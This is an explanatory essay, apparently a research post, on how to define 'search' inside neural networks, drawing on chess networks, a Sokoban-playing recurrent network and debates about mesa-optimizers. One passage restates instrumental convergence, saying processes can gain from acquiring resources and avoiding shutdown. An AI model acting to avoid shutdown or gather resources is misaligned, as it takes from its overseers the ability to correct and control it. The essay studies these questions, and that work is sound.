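The textbook's distinction matters in practice when the rules of a game change. Suppose a player can choose move A, which leads to a position with a 70% chance of winning, or move B, which leads to one with a 40% chance. An accurate action-value network outputs 70 and 40, and both the state-value and action-value policies choose A. Then the rules change so that A leads to a position with only a 10% chance. If someone updates the program that computes the position after each move, the state-value policy compares 10 with 40 and switches to B. The action-value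 network still outputs 70 and 40, so its policy keeps choosing A until someone retrains it.

So the consequences of a move affect the state-value policy's choice while the policy runs, but affect the action-value and cloning policies' choices only through past training. If search requires computing scores from predicted outcomes, only the state-value policy performs search.

On the looser reading, the action-value policy also qualifies, because its scores are forecasts of how the game will end. But this reading depends on what a score means to the people who trained the network. Suppose one company trains a network to predict whether an email is spam, and another trains one to predict whether the user will complain if the email reaches the inbox. If users complain about exactly the emails that are spam, the labels are identical and training can produce the same weights. Only the second network's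 output would forecast a consequence, so the reading would treat the two networks differently even though they have the same internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a definition based on that structure.

The stricter reading also needs to specify what counts as an outcome. The action-value network receives 77 characters that describe the position, followed by one token for the move. Someone could call this annotated position the "outcome" of choosing the move. Similarly, a programmer could write each label under a photograph and have a network score the captioned pictures for accuracy, which would make a classifier that scores what each label "leads to". To rule out this classifier, the definition has to require that the predicted outcome contain more than a record of the choice. Making a move on the board, unlike writing down its name, can change which pieces attack each other.

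In chess software, a node is a position that the program evaluates, so calling something a one-node search describes a setting rather than a view about search. Ruoss and colleagues' appendix describes their test of another system's value network as a search limited to one node for every legal move, which appears to support the critics, but it also describes the policy network's single forward pass as a one-node search. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) used the same one-node setting for each legal move and still described the evaluation as being without search. Miłosz and colleagues use the most cautious wording, grouping this method with single-pass policies as "almost eliminating" search.

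When the networks of Ruoss and colleagues played on Lichess, the surrounding program also did some lookahead. The networks receive only the current position, so they can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which is a draw. The program therefore checked for such moves and set their predicted winning chance to 50%.

The other problem arose in positions that were already won. A move that forces checkmate in three and one that forces it in five both fall into the highest bin, so the policy may pick either. On the next turn it may switch to a different winning idea, and sometimes it never finishes the game. When the top five moves all scored above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played the one that Stockfish preferred. The "searchless" player therefore relied on a search engine to finish won games. Evaluating consequences one move at a time is limited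 because every move can lead to a good position without the sequence leading to checkmate.

### What a deeper search adds

The same study compared one-move look-ahead with a full tree search in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Each system's network has two outputs, a *policy head* that gives a probability for each move and a *value head* that predicts the result of the game. Normally, a tree search uses the policy head to guide which moves it explores and the value head to score the positions it reaches. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's policy head is trained to predict how often such a search visited each move, and its value head is trained to predict who won.

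Ruoss and colleagues tested each system in three ways: playing the policy head's top move, using the value head to score the position after every legal move, and running 400 simulations of tree search.

| | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, time per position | 4.5 ms | 127.1 ms | 293.1 ms |
| Leela Chess Zero, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
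| Leela Chess Zero, time per position | 4.3 ms | 116.8 ms | 116.1 ms |

Switching from policy to value added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, while switching from value to tree search added 478 and 440. By this measure, the one-move method is closer to the plain classifier than to what people usually call search. The first switch also does more than add lookahead, because it replaces one network output with another that was trained on a different target.

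*Approximation in Value Space* (2019), Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, helps to explain the second step. Bertsekas notes that deeper look-ahead can usually work with a less accurate evaluator because it treats more of the coming steps exactly, though one can construct exceptions. Ye and colleagues found a practical case where search barely helped. With 100,000 training games, their cloning policy reached 1467 Elo alone and 1469 when 100 simulations of tree search combined it with the state-value network.

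The table also doesn't support defining search by playing strength. Leela's policy head alone is 300 points stronger than AlphaZero's value head with one-move look-ahead, even though only AlphaZero's player evaluates the positions its moves lead to. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a more recent Leela network, BT4, won all five games against a human rated above 2100 using single forward passes of its policy network. Miłosz and colleagues consider "grandmaster" too strong a word for such networks, since nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of classical chess.

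A policy head can be this strong partly because its training targets came from searches. Its move probabilities predict what a tree search would favour, so its weights contain the results of looking ahead even if the network doesn't look ahead when it plays. We can't tell from these ratings whether Leela's forward pass also does some looking ahead, because that depends on the network's internals.

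DiffuSearch, a chess network built by Ye and colleagues, predicts its next move together with a continuation of several moves and the positions between them. After training on 10,000 games, it chose the same move as Stockfish 41% of the time. A version that predicted only the future moves, without the positions, did so 15% of the time. This suggests that representing consequences helped it choose. But DiffuSearch produces one continuation rather than one for each possible first move, so it can use predicted consequences without comparing the outcomes of several candidates. Ye and colleagues called this *implicit search* and left DiffuSearch's entry in the search column blank.

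### A goal that can be changed

Wentworth proposed a different criterion. He defines a *general-purpose search* as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The important property is that the process is *retargetable*, meaning that it returns a plan for a different goal when given one. For example, a route finder can plan a trip from Los Angeles to either Seattle or Sacramento without any change to its code.

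Wentworth was responding to people who pictured search as "babble and prune", generating complete candidates and discarding the bad ones. He thought people rarely plan this way. For example, someone who needs groceries in a busy week first looks for a gap in their calendar, because time is their tightest constraint, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they also need to go home afterwards, which favours the end of the day. Each step rules out many plans at once, just as spotting a threat lets a chess player rule out many moves.

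In this account, we instead evaluate consequences to judge whether a search has worked, by checking whether the plan it returned achieves the goal. This check doesn't show what the search did internally to find the plan.

Wentworth also argued that training should favour retargetable search because search problems contain smaller search problems. For example, the route to Seattle may pass through Sacramento. A process that accepts any destination can call itself to find the route to Sacramento, which a process that only finds routes to Seattle can't do.

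The classifier appears to fail this requirement, since its criterion is fixed in its weights. But Wentworth's definition accepts a "problem or goal", and one could describe each photograph as a new problem and the best-scoring label as the network's answer. To exclude the classifier, we have to require that the goal can vary, not just the situation. Most chess engines would then fail too, because they accept any position but always play to win.

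The chess policies can be retargeted slightly by editing the program around the network. Replacing argmin with argmax makes the state-value policy choose the move that most helps its opponent. Choosing the move whose value is closest to 50% would make it aim for balanced positions. The cloning policy is harder to retarget because its least probable move is the one Stockfish is least likely to play, which need not be the worst. Ruoss and colleagues measured how closely each network's ranking of all legal moves agreed with Stockfish's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The cloning network scored 0.116, compared with 0.215 for the state-value network and 0.259 for the action-value network. All these changes are to the code rather than to an input, and they only allow goals that can be expressed as a winning chance, which excludes a goal such as capturing a queen.

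CLIP does better here than any of the chess policies. A user can give it a phrase and a million photographs and ask for the best match. The photographs are the candidates, and the phrase is a goal that the user can change. The attention heads that pick out fruit from a list are similar, because inserting a different query vector makes them pick out something else. The objection that a photograph or a fruit isn't a plan brings back the requirement about consequences, because it assumes that a plan leads to something.

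### Sourbut's matrix inversion

Sourbut agreed with much of Wentworth's post but thought the definition slightly too broad, because it seems to include solving least-squares problems by matrix inversion. *Least squares* is a standard way to fit a line to data: it finds the line with the smallest total squared error. Suppose we want a line through the origin, y = mx, that comes as close as possible to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). The formula for the slope is

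m = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) / (x₁² + x₂²) = (2 + 6) / (1 + 4) = 1.6

The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, for a total of 0.20. Slopes of 1.5 and 1.7 each give a total of 0.25. If the second point moves to (2, 5), the formula gives a slope of 2.4. With more variables, the method inverts a matrix instead of dividing, but is otherwise the same.

This procedure accepts any set of points and returns the best answer to each problem. It never evaluates 1.5, 1.7 or any other slope; we compared those only to check the result. Sourbut classed matrix inversion as a powerful heuristic that produces a good proposal, not as search, because nothing evaluates the proposal. He allowed that requiring "a fairly broad range" of problems might be enough to exclude it, but the definition doesn't specify how broad the range must be.

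In his view, the search happens when someone decides to use matrix inversion. They notice what kind of problem they have, recall the method, judge that it will work, and apply it. A skilled person may consider only this one method. Counting this as search is looser than his own requirement that proper deliberation have at least two candidates. He explained that the person could have thought of other methods, or could have rejected this one because the problem had too many dimensions.

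A table of stored answers creates the same difficulty. Suppose a company works out the best route in each direction between every pair of 1,000 towns and saves all 999,000 routes. A program that looks up the right entry accepts many different goals and returns an excellent plan for each, but does no searching when it runs. Wentworth regarded stored solutions as a common way to speed up a search, and this program stores every solution. His definition concerns inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish the table from a route finder that computes the same answers.

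Requiring a system to weigh candidates would exclude both the formula and the table, but it would amount to restoring the generate-and-evaluate definition. Leon Lang suggested in the comments that the definition had applied all along, since a computer that lists the shops open at a given time still has to go through a database and check the entries. Wentworth replied that trying out candidates is fine once a problem is small, and that most of the work lies in reducing a large problem to small ones. That process may well end with a comparison among a few scored options, which an argmax classifier also performs.

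The table below compares the main cases. "Unseen candidates" means that the evaluator can score options that were absent from training.

| System | One evaluator, formally | Works on unseen candidates | Computes scores from predicted outcomes | Takes its goal as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Yes | No | No | No |
| CLIP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, when matching photographs to a phrase |
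| Chess: most probable move | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess: score for each move | Yes | Only in part | No | No |
| Chess: score for the position after each move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess: tree search with 400 simulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Least squares by formula | No candidates | No candidates | No | Yes |

The action-value network is marked "only in part" because it can score a familiar move in a new position but represents each of the 1,968 moves by a single token. Training has to give each token a useful vector, just as it has to give each class a row of W. The ability to score unseen candidates is also a matter of degree. When the 9-million-parameter version played a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, its Lichess rating fell from 2054 to 1539.

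Requiring the evaluator to assess consequences separates the state-value policy from the classifiers, for a reason that matters to safety. Requiring a changeable goal adds less than it seems to, because it excludes ordinary tree search but admits a formula. It would also exclude the kind of system Hubinger worried about, such as a maze network that plans routes to the green arrow and that no input could redirect to the exit. This network would be what Wentworth called "a hardcoded optimizer", which he contrasted with retargetable search.

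## Requiring iteration

An argmax classifier scores every class once, picks the highest and stops. A chess program running a tree search scores some positions, then uses the results to choose which ones to score next. A definition of search could therefore require the process to be iterative, with several rounds of scoring.

Some descriptions of search already include iteration. In *Searching for Search*, Kees and janus observed that the standard examples tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations for "iterative refinement" of the solution space. They were describing typical cases, not stating a requirement.

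Hudson made iteration part of a definition. On this account, a search uses its input and background assumptions to generate initial sets of options, repeatedly uses those sets to generate new ones, and ends by choosing a single action. The options can be actions, outcomes or points in between, such as a narrow passage in a maze. Hudson wanted to cover three very different methods:

- **Babble and prune** generates random options and uses the best ones to guide the next round.
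- **Stochastic gradient descent** keeps a single option and modifies it in every round.
- **Binary search** starts with all the options and discards half of them in every round.

Hudson thought this definition covered everything one could reasonably call search, but found it far too broad to help find search inside a network. It doesn't require a process to score anything, and it includes the argmax classifier. With the logits from the earlier example (2.5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "truck"), the initial set is {cat, dog, truck}. Comparing the first two logits eliminates "dog" and leaves {cat, truck}, and one more comparison leaves {cat}. Each set comes from the one before it, and the process ends with a single choice.

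### The same argmax with and without a loop

A computer that does one thing at a time finds an argmax this way. It starts with the first class as the best so far and compares it with each later class in turn, keeping whichever scores higher. For a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, that takes 261,999 comparisons. Parallel hardware can instead compare the tokens in pairs, then pair up the higher-scoring ones and repeat, finishing in 18 rounds. Hardware that can compare every possible pair at once needs only one round of comparisons.

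All these methods return the same token from the same logits. If repetition were all that search required, the same trained classifier would perform search on one machine and not on another.

A *winner-take-all circuit* repeats itself more thoroughly. It has one unit for each candidate, and the units suppress one another until only one is active. Suppose that in each round every unit loses 0.4 times the total activity of the others, and that negative results become 0. Starting from the three logits, the circuit runs as follows:

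| Round | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |

Each round depends on the result of the previous one, so this is iteration by any ordinary standard. But the circuit only finds the largest of three numbers. It never goes back to the photograph or adds a class to the ones it started with.

### Letting scores decide what to evaluate next

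A stronger requirement is that earlier scores must affect which candidates the process evaluates next. Requiring only that scores affect which candidates remain would not be enough, because the winner-take-all circuit also drops "dog" based on its score.

This version excludes the ordinary argmax classifier, no matter how the hardware computes the argmax, because the network computes all three logits regardless of their values. It also excludes the chess policies that score every legal move once.

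Requiring iteration also excludes some clear cases of search. Someone who tests all 1,000 padlock codes at once, on 1,000 identical padlocks, searches exhaustively without iterating. Testing the codes in order wouldn't meet the requirement either, because the failure of one code doesn't affect which code comes next.

Tree search can also fail this requirement. Suppose a player can choose move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 5 and 3 to the player. The opponent will choose the one that is worse for the player, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 2, so B is worth at most 2. A program that uses *alpha–beta pruning*, a standard shortcut in chess engines, skips the other reply to B because it can't change the decision. A simpler program evaluates all four positions and also chooses A. Earlier scores affect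 what gets evaluated only in the program with pruning, so only that program would count as searching.

TreeQN, Hubinger and colleagues' own example of an optimizer, fails for the same reason, because it computes every state in its tree regardless of the values.

Gradient descent meets the iteration requirement, although it handles only one candidate at a time. In the earlier least-squares example, the formula gave the best slope, 1.6, in a single step. Gradient descent could start from a slope of 1 and, with a suitable step size, move to 1.3, 1.45 and 1.525, halving the remaining distance each time. It calculates each slope from the previous slope and the gradient of the error there. It never compares two slopes, and it doesn't need to calculate the error itself.

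People disagree about whether gradient descent is search. Hudson included it, while Kees and janus listed it with natural selection among the disputed cases. Sourbut classed each step as a reaction but added that trying several step sizes and keeping the best would introduce a little proper deliberation. Requiring at least two candidates per round would exclude gradient descent, but it would also exclude binary search, which checks only one entry per round.

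The stronger version also still counts some classifiers as search. Suppose engineers sort the three classes into groups. The network first scores "animal" and "vehicle", then computes logits only for the classes in the winning group. If "animal" wins, the network never scores "truck", so an earlier score has determined what it evaluates. Extreme classifiers that use rough scores to shortlist labels qualify for the same reason.

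A language model whose software always takes the most probable token also meets the iteration requirement. Once the software chooses "The" as the first word, the model scores only continuations of "The". Programmers call this method *greedy search*, though it amounts to a series of classifications.

| Process | Several rounds | Scores affect what it evaluates next |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax with all comparisons at once | No | No |
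| Argmax by a loop or winner-take-all circuit | Yes | No |
| All padlock codes at once | No | No |
| Tree search that evaluates every position | Yes | No |
| Tree search with alpha–beta pruning | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier with grouped classes | Yes | Yes |

The stronger version therefore doesn't count *every* argmax classifier as performing search. It still allows trivial cases, since an engineer can make a classifier qualify by arranging its classes in groups.

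### How much iteration fits into a forward pass

A network can iterate without a loop. An engineer could build the winner-take-all circuit as three layers with identical weights, one layer for each round. But a fixed number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another.

Kees and janus made this point about transformers. Information in a forward pass moves only upwards through the layers, which strictly limits the number of serial steps. The layers also don't share weights, so successive rounds need separate copies of the evaluator, as parallel scoring at one position does. Hudson concluded that a forward pass can only approximate a search of unlimited length with a series of heuristics, and that this makes searching harder to distinguish from following heuristics.

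A search limited to a few rounds can still check many candidates. Binary search takes about 20 rounds to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, checking one entry per round. A program could instead check 1,000 evenly spaced entries at once, which narrows the list to about 1,000 names, and then check all of those in a second round. It would check about 2,000 entries in total. A wide network with few layers could also use fewer rounds by checking more candidates in each. If it checked all million entries at once, it would find the same name but would no longer meet the stronger requirement.

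Some evidence suggests that transformers refine their answers from layer to layer. Under the *logit lens*, a method that converts the activity of middle layers into token scores, they often appear to find candidate answers early and update them later. Kees and janus suggested that a transformer might use early candidates to identify constraints on the answer, then use those constraints to find better candidates. This would be real feedback, but they offered it only as a possibility. A classifier's score for "cat" could also rise from layer to layer just because later layers recognise more of the cat.

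### Thinking time in Sokoban

Recurrent networks are less restricted, because they run the same layers repeatedly and store the results. The one researchers have studied most closely on this question plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play the game by reinforcement learning, without building in a search procedure or a model of the rules. One of their tests for planning was whether the network could use extra thinking time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy to find out what happens during that time.

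The network has three recurrent layers. Each contains 32 *channels*, grids with one number for every square of the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and the output of the last layer feeds back into the first. It therefore has nine layers of sequential computation per move. It also keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

Researchers give the network a thinking step by showing it the same board again without carrying out its move. Six thinking steps at the start of a level added 54 layers of computation and raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, although the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. An image classifier would gain nothing from seeing the same photograph six more times, because it would compute the same logits each time.

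The extra time seems to prevent premature moves. In levels that the network could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without those steps. The network also gains time by walking in circles, mostly near the start of a level. Six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles.

Taufeeque and colleagues read the network's plans by training probes to predict where it would push each box. The plans became longer and more accurate during thinking steps. While the network walked in circles, the probes' F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100%, rose by an average of 0.96 percentage points per move, compared with 0.60 at other times. *Pacing outside the box*, a forum post about this network, describes the benefit of thinking time as "highly suggestive of planning".

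Improvement over time doesn't establish feedback, though. The winner-take-all circuit also separates its candidates more clearly with every round, but it evaluates nothing new. Whether the Sokoban network does more than this depends on how it builds its plans.

### How the network extends and drops paths

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a separately trained network of the same type. Using probes, they watched plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route, then replaced it when it turned out to be blocked. Editing the plans in the last layer made the player take a longer route than usual 98.8% of the time and push a box along a longer route 80.6% of the time.

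The growth from both ends is easy to miss. Du and Chung (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026) gave AI agents the same research question and a trained network, and the agents rediscovered about three quarters of the findings but missed the growth from both ends. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Interpreting learned search*, 2025) did find the mechanism, in the weights of the network from the 2024 study.

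Some of its channels represent paths. A "box down" channel, for example, has a high value on each square from which the network plans to push a box down. The network builds paths from these values as follows:

1. It starts short segments at the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends the segments by one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't go on.
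3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop the path. These values can also spread back along the path and weaken it.
4. Where different directions compete on the same square, they suppress each other until the strongest remains.

The third step provides the feedback needed to meet the stronger requirement. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall, and ran into another wall. Negative values spread from that wall back to the junction and weakened the path there. The network then extended the path in the other direction, where it connected with the path from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network never turned back and instead planned a route through the wall.

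They tested this on a larger scale with positions from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in channels for long-term plans and 48.9% of the time in channels for the next few moves. The second figure may be lower partly because negative values have other uses in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

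### An argmax inside a larger process

That competition is a learned winner-take-all circuit like the one in the table of logits. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated it in a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. At first, both routes have similar values on the box's square. Over the next two moves, the slightly stronger direction suppresses the other, which approximates an argmax. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

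The argmax in the Sokoban network is much the same calculation as a classifier's last step, but a classifier outputs the winning class, while the network uses the winning direction to determine which squares the path reaches next. A wall on one of those squares can reverse the choice. The argmax is one part of a process that also extends paths, tests them against the board and abandons some of them.

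This process depends on remembering earlier results. Removing what the path channels had carried over from previous moves, while letting them respond normally to the current board, lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other channels lowered it by only 10.5%. There are 59 path channels and 37 others, but removing the memory of a random 37 path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

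The number of rounds limits how far ahead the network can plan, because each layer can extend a path by only one square. In a level of 20 by 20 squares, paths had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. More rounds don't always help. The network solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones no matter how many thinking steps it had, because the values fade as a path gets longer and distant segments never connect. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 kept the values strong enough to solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

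The rounds also serve partly as an evaluator. The network usually chooses the shorter of two paths, as expected after training that penalised every move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the shorter path normally wins because it connects first, and that the values in the path channels don't measure length. To test this, they gave the network two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left. It chose the longer path, which arrived with higher values. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

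In this case, the same values represent a path, record how well it is doing and determine whether it is kept. That doesn't fit neatly into the generate-and-evaluate definition, in which a process first produces a candidate and then scores it.

### Whether the researchers call it search

The researchers changed their view between the two studies. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a version of the generate-and-evaluate definition in which the candidates are complete or partial plans, scored by their predicted outcomes. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They found no sign that it held several plans at once, and their probes could not read a value for each plan. The benefit of thinking steps also didn't correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore in the same level. They allowed that the network might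 be searching with a different heuristic.

By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues had found competing paths and a mechanism for choosing between them. They now described the path values as analogous to a value function and called the network a mesa-optimizer. They still considered it unlike classical search in some ways, since it plans for each box separately and each layer has its own version of the plan. Their account is incomplete, because they could not label 21 of the 96 channels or explain what determines when the network switches between boxes.

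The change is partly due to a difference in what counted as a value. The 2024 work used probes to look for a separate number that rated each plan, while the 2025 study treats the strength of a path as its rating. Treating strength as a score is more justified here than it was for "rabbit" and "habit". A path loses strength when an obstacle blocks it further along, so its strength partly reflects where it leads.

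## Accepting the classifier as search of a minimal kind, or dropping the definition

The Sokoban network chooses between directions with much the same calculation as a classifier's argmax, so perhaps the definition should include both. Researchers could then describe how the two differ without arguing over which one counts as search. Other researchers have treated search as a matter of degree, looked for its parts separately, or studied a narrower property that experiments can detect.

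### Accepting the result

Sourbut went further and accepted that his scheme applies to "essentially everything", including a rock. He admitted that the analysis felt somewhat vacuous, but he kept it because it breaks every decision into the same parts, which makes very different systems comparable. Even for a reaction, which has only one candidate, one can ask which heuristics produce that candidate and whether several reactions could combine into proper deliberation.

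The scheme also helps explain why some processes achieve their goals better than others. According to Sourbut, a process becomes stronger if it generates better proposals, if its evaluator tracks the relevant facts more closely, or if it can consider more proposals with the same computation. He thought most discussions neglected the quality of the proposals.

Distinguishing the candidates from the evaluator is useful even for the classifier with the classes "cat", "dog" and "truck". If it labels a dog "cat", the error is in its evaluator, and more training may help. If it labels a fox "dog", better scoring can't produce the right answer, because "fox" is not among its candidates. A chess program that considers every legal move can only make evaluation errors.

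One can accept the classifier as search without treating it as dangerous. Sourbut used his scheme to restate *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims. If a process can't reliably reach its goal in one round, it will usually do better by taking actions that lead to further rounds directed at similar goals. Learning, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown can all help. The argument doesn't apply to an image classifier, because its scores don't depend on whether anyone will run it again.

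If every argmax classifier counts as performing search, the word "search" is no longer very informative. Finding search in a network that ends in an argmax is no evidence about whether the network also plans. Hubinger and colleagues would need another term for the models they had in mind.

### Search as a matter of degree

Ivan Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) disputes one of the reasons for expecting trained models to search. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training favours simple models, and that search can be a compressed form of a complicated policy. A model that searches needs to store only a way of finding good actions, rather than the right action for every situation.

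Vendrov replied that the shortest program is often very slow. For example, sorting a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order takes very little code but a huge amount of computation. Gradient descent works with a network whose computation is fixed, so computation spent on search can't be used for better heuristics. Vendrov granted that search might still beat heuristics in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes.

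When a reader asked whether a model must be all search or no search, Vendrov agreed that search is a continuum. A program is more search-like if it enumerates possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less so if it maps inputs directly to actions. A* is a clear example of search because it typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems. A thermostat is close to the opposite end, as are methods that solve equations without trying any candidates.

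On such a scale, one could say that a classifier barely searches without having to defend a cutoff, but this depends on what the scale measures.

A note that Vendrov added to the post measures how search-like a system is by its number of candidates. By this measure, a classifier with 8.6 million labels is far more search-like than a person who solves a hard problem by considering a few dozen possibilities. Vendrov accepted that such a person is "not very search-like". Wentworth objected that he didn't mean this by search, and he thought most others didn't either. In his view, working with subproblems and analogies is a more advanced way of searching, and the arguments about mesa-optimizers concern this kind of general problem solving.

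Another of Vendrov's remarks suggests measuring how much the search contributes to the result. Suppose a network runs five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then outputs an action. Vendrov wouldn't call this very search-like, because most of the optimization comes from whatever set up the starting point and the error signal.

Estimating how much the comparison between candidates contributes by removing it and checking how much worse the answers get gives the wrong result for a classifier. If a network with 1,000 classes is right 90% of the time, replacing its argmax with a random choice of class lowers its accuracy to 0.1%. The comparison appears to account for nearly all of the accuracy, because the logits have no effect until something picks the largest.

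The amount of computation per candidate is a better measure, because it puts classifiers near zero no matter how many classes they have. Suppose that the layers before the last take 4 billion multiplications and produce a hidden vector with 2,048 entries. Each class then takes only 2,048 more multiplications, about a two-millionth as many. A chess program that runs a network of this size on the position after each legal move does 4 billion multiplications for every candidate.

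But it also puts the program that looks for a whole number with x² + x = 156 near zero, since testing each number takes only one multiplication and one addition. Measuring how far scores depend on predicted consequences has the same drawback. A scale needs no cutoff, but it misplaces the same cases as the condition it is based on.

### Looking for the parts of search

Having found a general definition too broad to use, Hudson suggested looking for the substeps of search, which researchers might recognise more easily than the whole. Hudson listed ten possible substeps, several of which an ordinary classifier already performs:

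| Substep | What it does | In an argmax classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Produces new options | No, the classes are fixed |
| Eliminating | Removes options | Only as part of the argmax |
| Evaluating | Gives options scores | Yes, the logits |
| Comparing | Ranks options without scoring them | No |
| Modifying | Changes properties of options | No |
| Merging | Combines options into fewer | No |
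| Splitting | Divides options into more | No |
| Thinking | Keeps the options but changes how the process considers the input | Arguably, in every hidden layer |
| Rearranging | Regroups or reorders options | No |
| Selecting | Restricts later steps to some options, or makes the final choice | Yes, the argmax |

Every argmax classifier evaluates and selects, so finding either substep in a network can't be strong evidence of search, although Hudson expected that finding individual substeps would be. Generating and modifying are more informative, but researchers still have to establish that a changing pattern inside the network represents an option, since every layer changes the vectors it receives.

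The substeps also overlap, since merging two options can have the same effect as modifying one and eliminating the other. Hudson noted that researchers might therefore understand what a network does in one case without knowing how it would behave in another.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is an example of what this approach can achieve. In the Sokoban network, starting paths, extending them, cutting them back and choosing between them correspond roughly to generating, modifying, eliminating and selecting. The researchers first established that the path channels represent options. When they changed the values in these channels, the player took the intended alternative action 88% of the time.

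The weights that extend paths encode how each push changes a box's position. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Making these weights 1.4 times as large in the original network let it solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, though it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10.

Hudson had become less hopeful by the time the proposal appeared. The post presents substeps only as a way to reduce the difficulties, and its main conclusion is that looking for search inside networks may not be worthwhile. Many processes that fit Hudson's definition have no overall goal, so finding all their parts might not reveal a goal.

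### Studying look-ahead instead

Another option is to drop the general definition and study something more specific. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network uses *look-ahead* when it runs without tree search. They meant that the network represents particular moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move.

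The policy network is an argmax classifier whose classes are moves, so its last layer can't settle whether it performs search. But the network is easier to study because it is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and information about a move tends to be in the tokens for the squares involved in that move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, since these might not require look-ahead, and those that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The researchers counted each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

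For their main test, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but not the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the changed board. If this made the right move much less likely, the square must have held information that mattered to Leela's choice.

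They measured the effect in *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the right move's probability to the total probability of all other moves. For example, a drop of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activity where the third move lands, in layer 10 | Log odds fall by 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most important of the 61 other squares |
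| Block one connection, from the third move's square to the first's | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Blocking the same attention head's other 4,095 connections together has a much smaller effect |
| Block heads that track where the third move's piece could go next | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect for heads that track other pieces |
| Train a probe to predict the third move | 92% accuracy | 15% for a network with random weights |

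The probe shows only that information about the third move is present. The interventions show that Leela uses information on that move's square, and blocking a single connection has a large effect for such a very small change. The third test used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that the move had further consequences to work out.

In episode 38.3 of AXRP, Filan asked Erik Jenner how the team had defined look-ahead. Jenner said they would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something broader. They chose the definition mainly because "that's what we can show the model is actually doing", not because they had worked out which kinds of planning would be dangerous. He added that some puzzles showed no effect, even after filtering.

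Look-ahead is neither necessary nor sufficient for search. Someone who tries every code on a padlock is searching without looking ahead. Leela could look ahead along a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move without comparing the two. Jenner and colleagues therefore avoided calling their result search.

One critic doubted that it was even evidence of an algorithm, since Leela might have memorized patterns that span several moves, including which squares the pieces need to reach later. To test this, the critic gave the network 1,895 composed problems, each with only one winning move, and it chose the right first move in slightly more than half. But on the checkmates it solved, it estimated White's chance of winning at only about 40%, compared with about 30% on those it missed. A player who had found the checkmate would be almost certain of winning.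 The network also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones.

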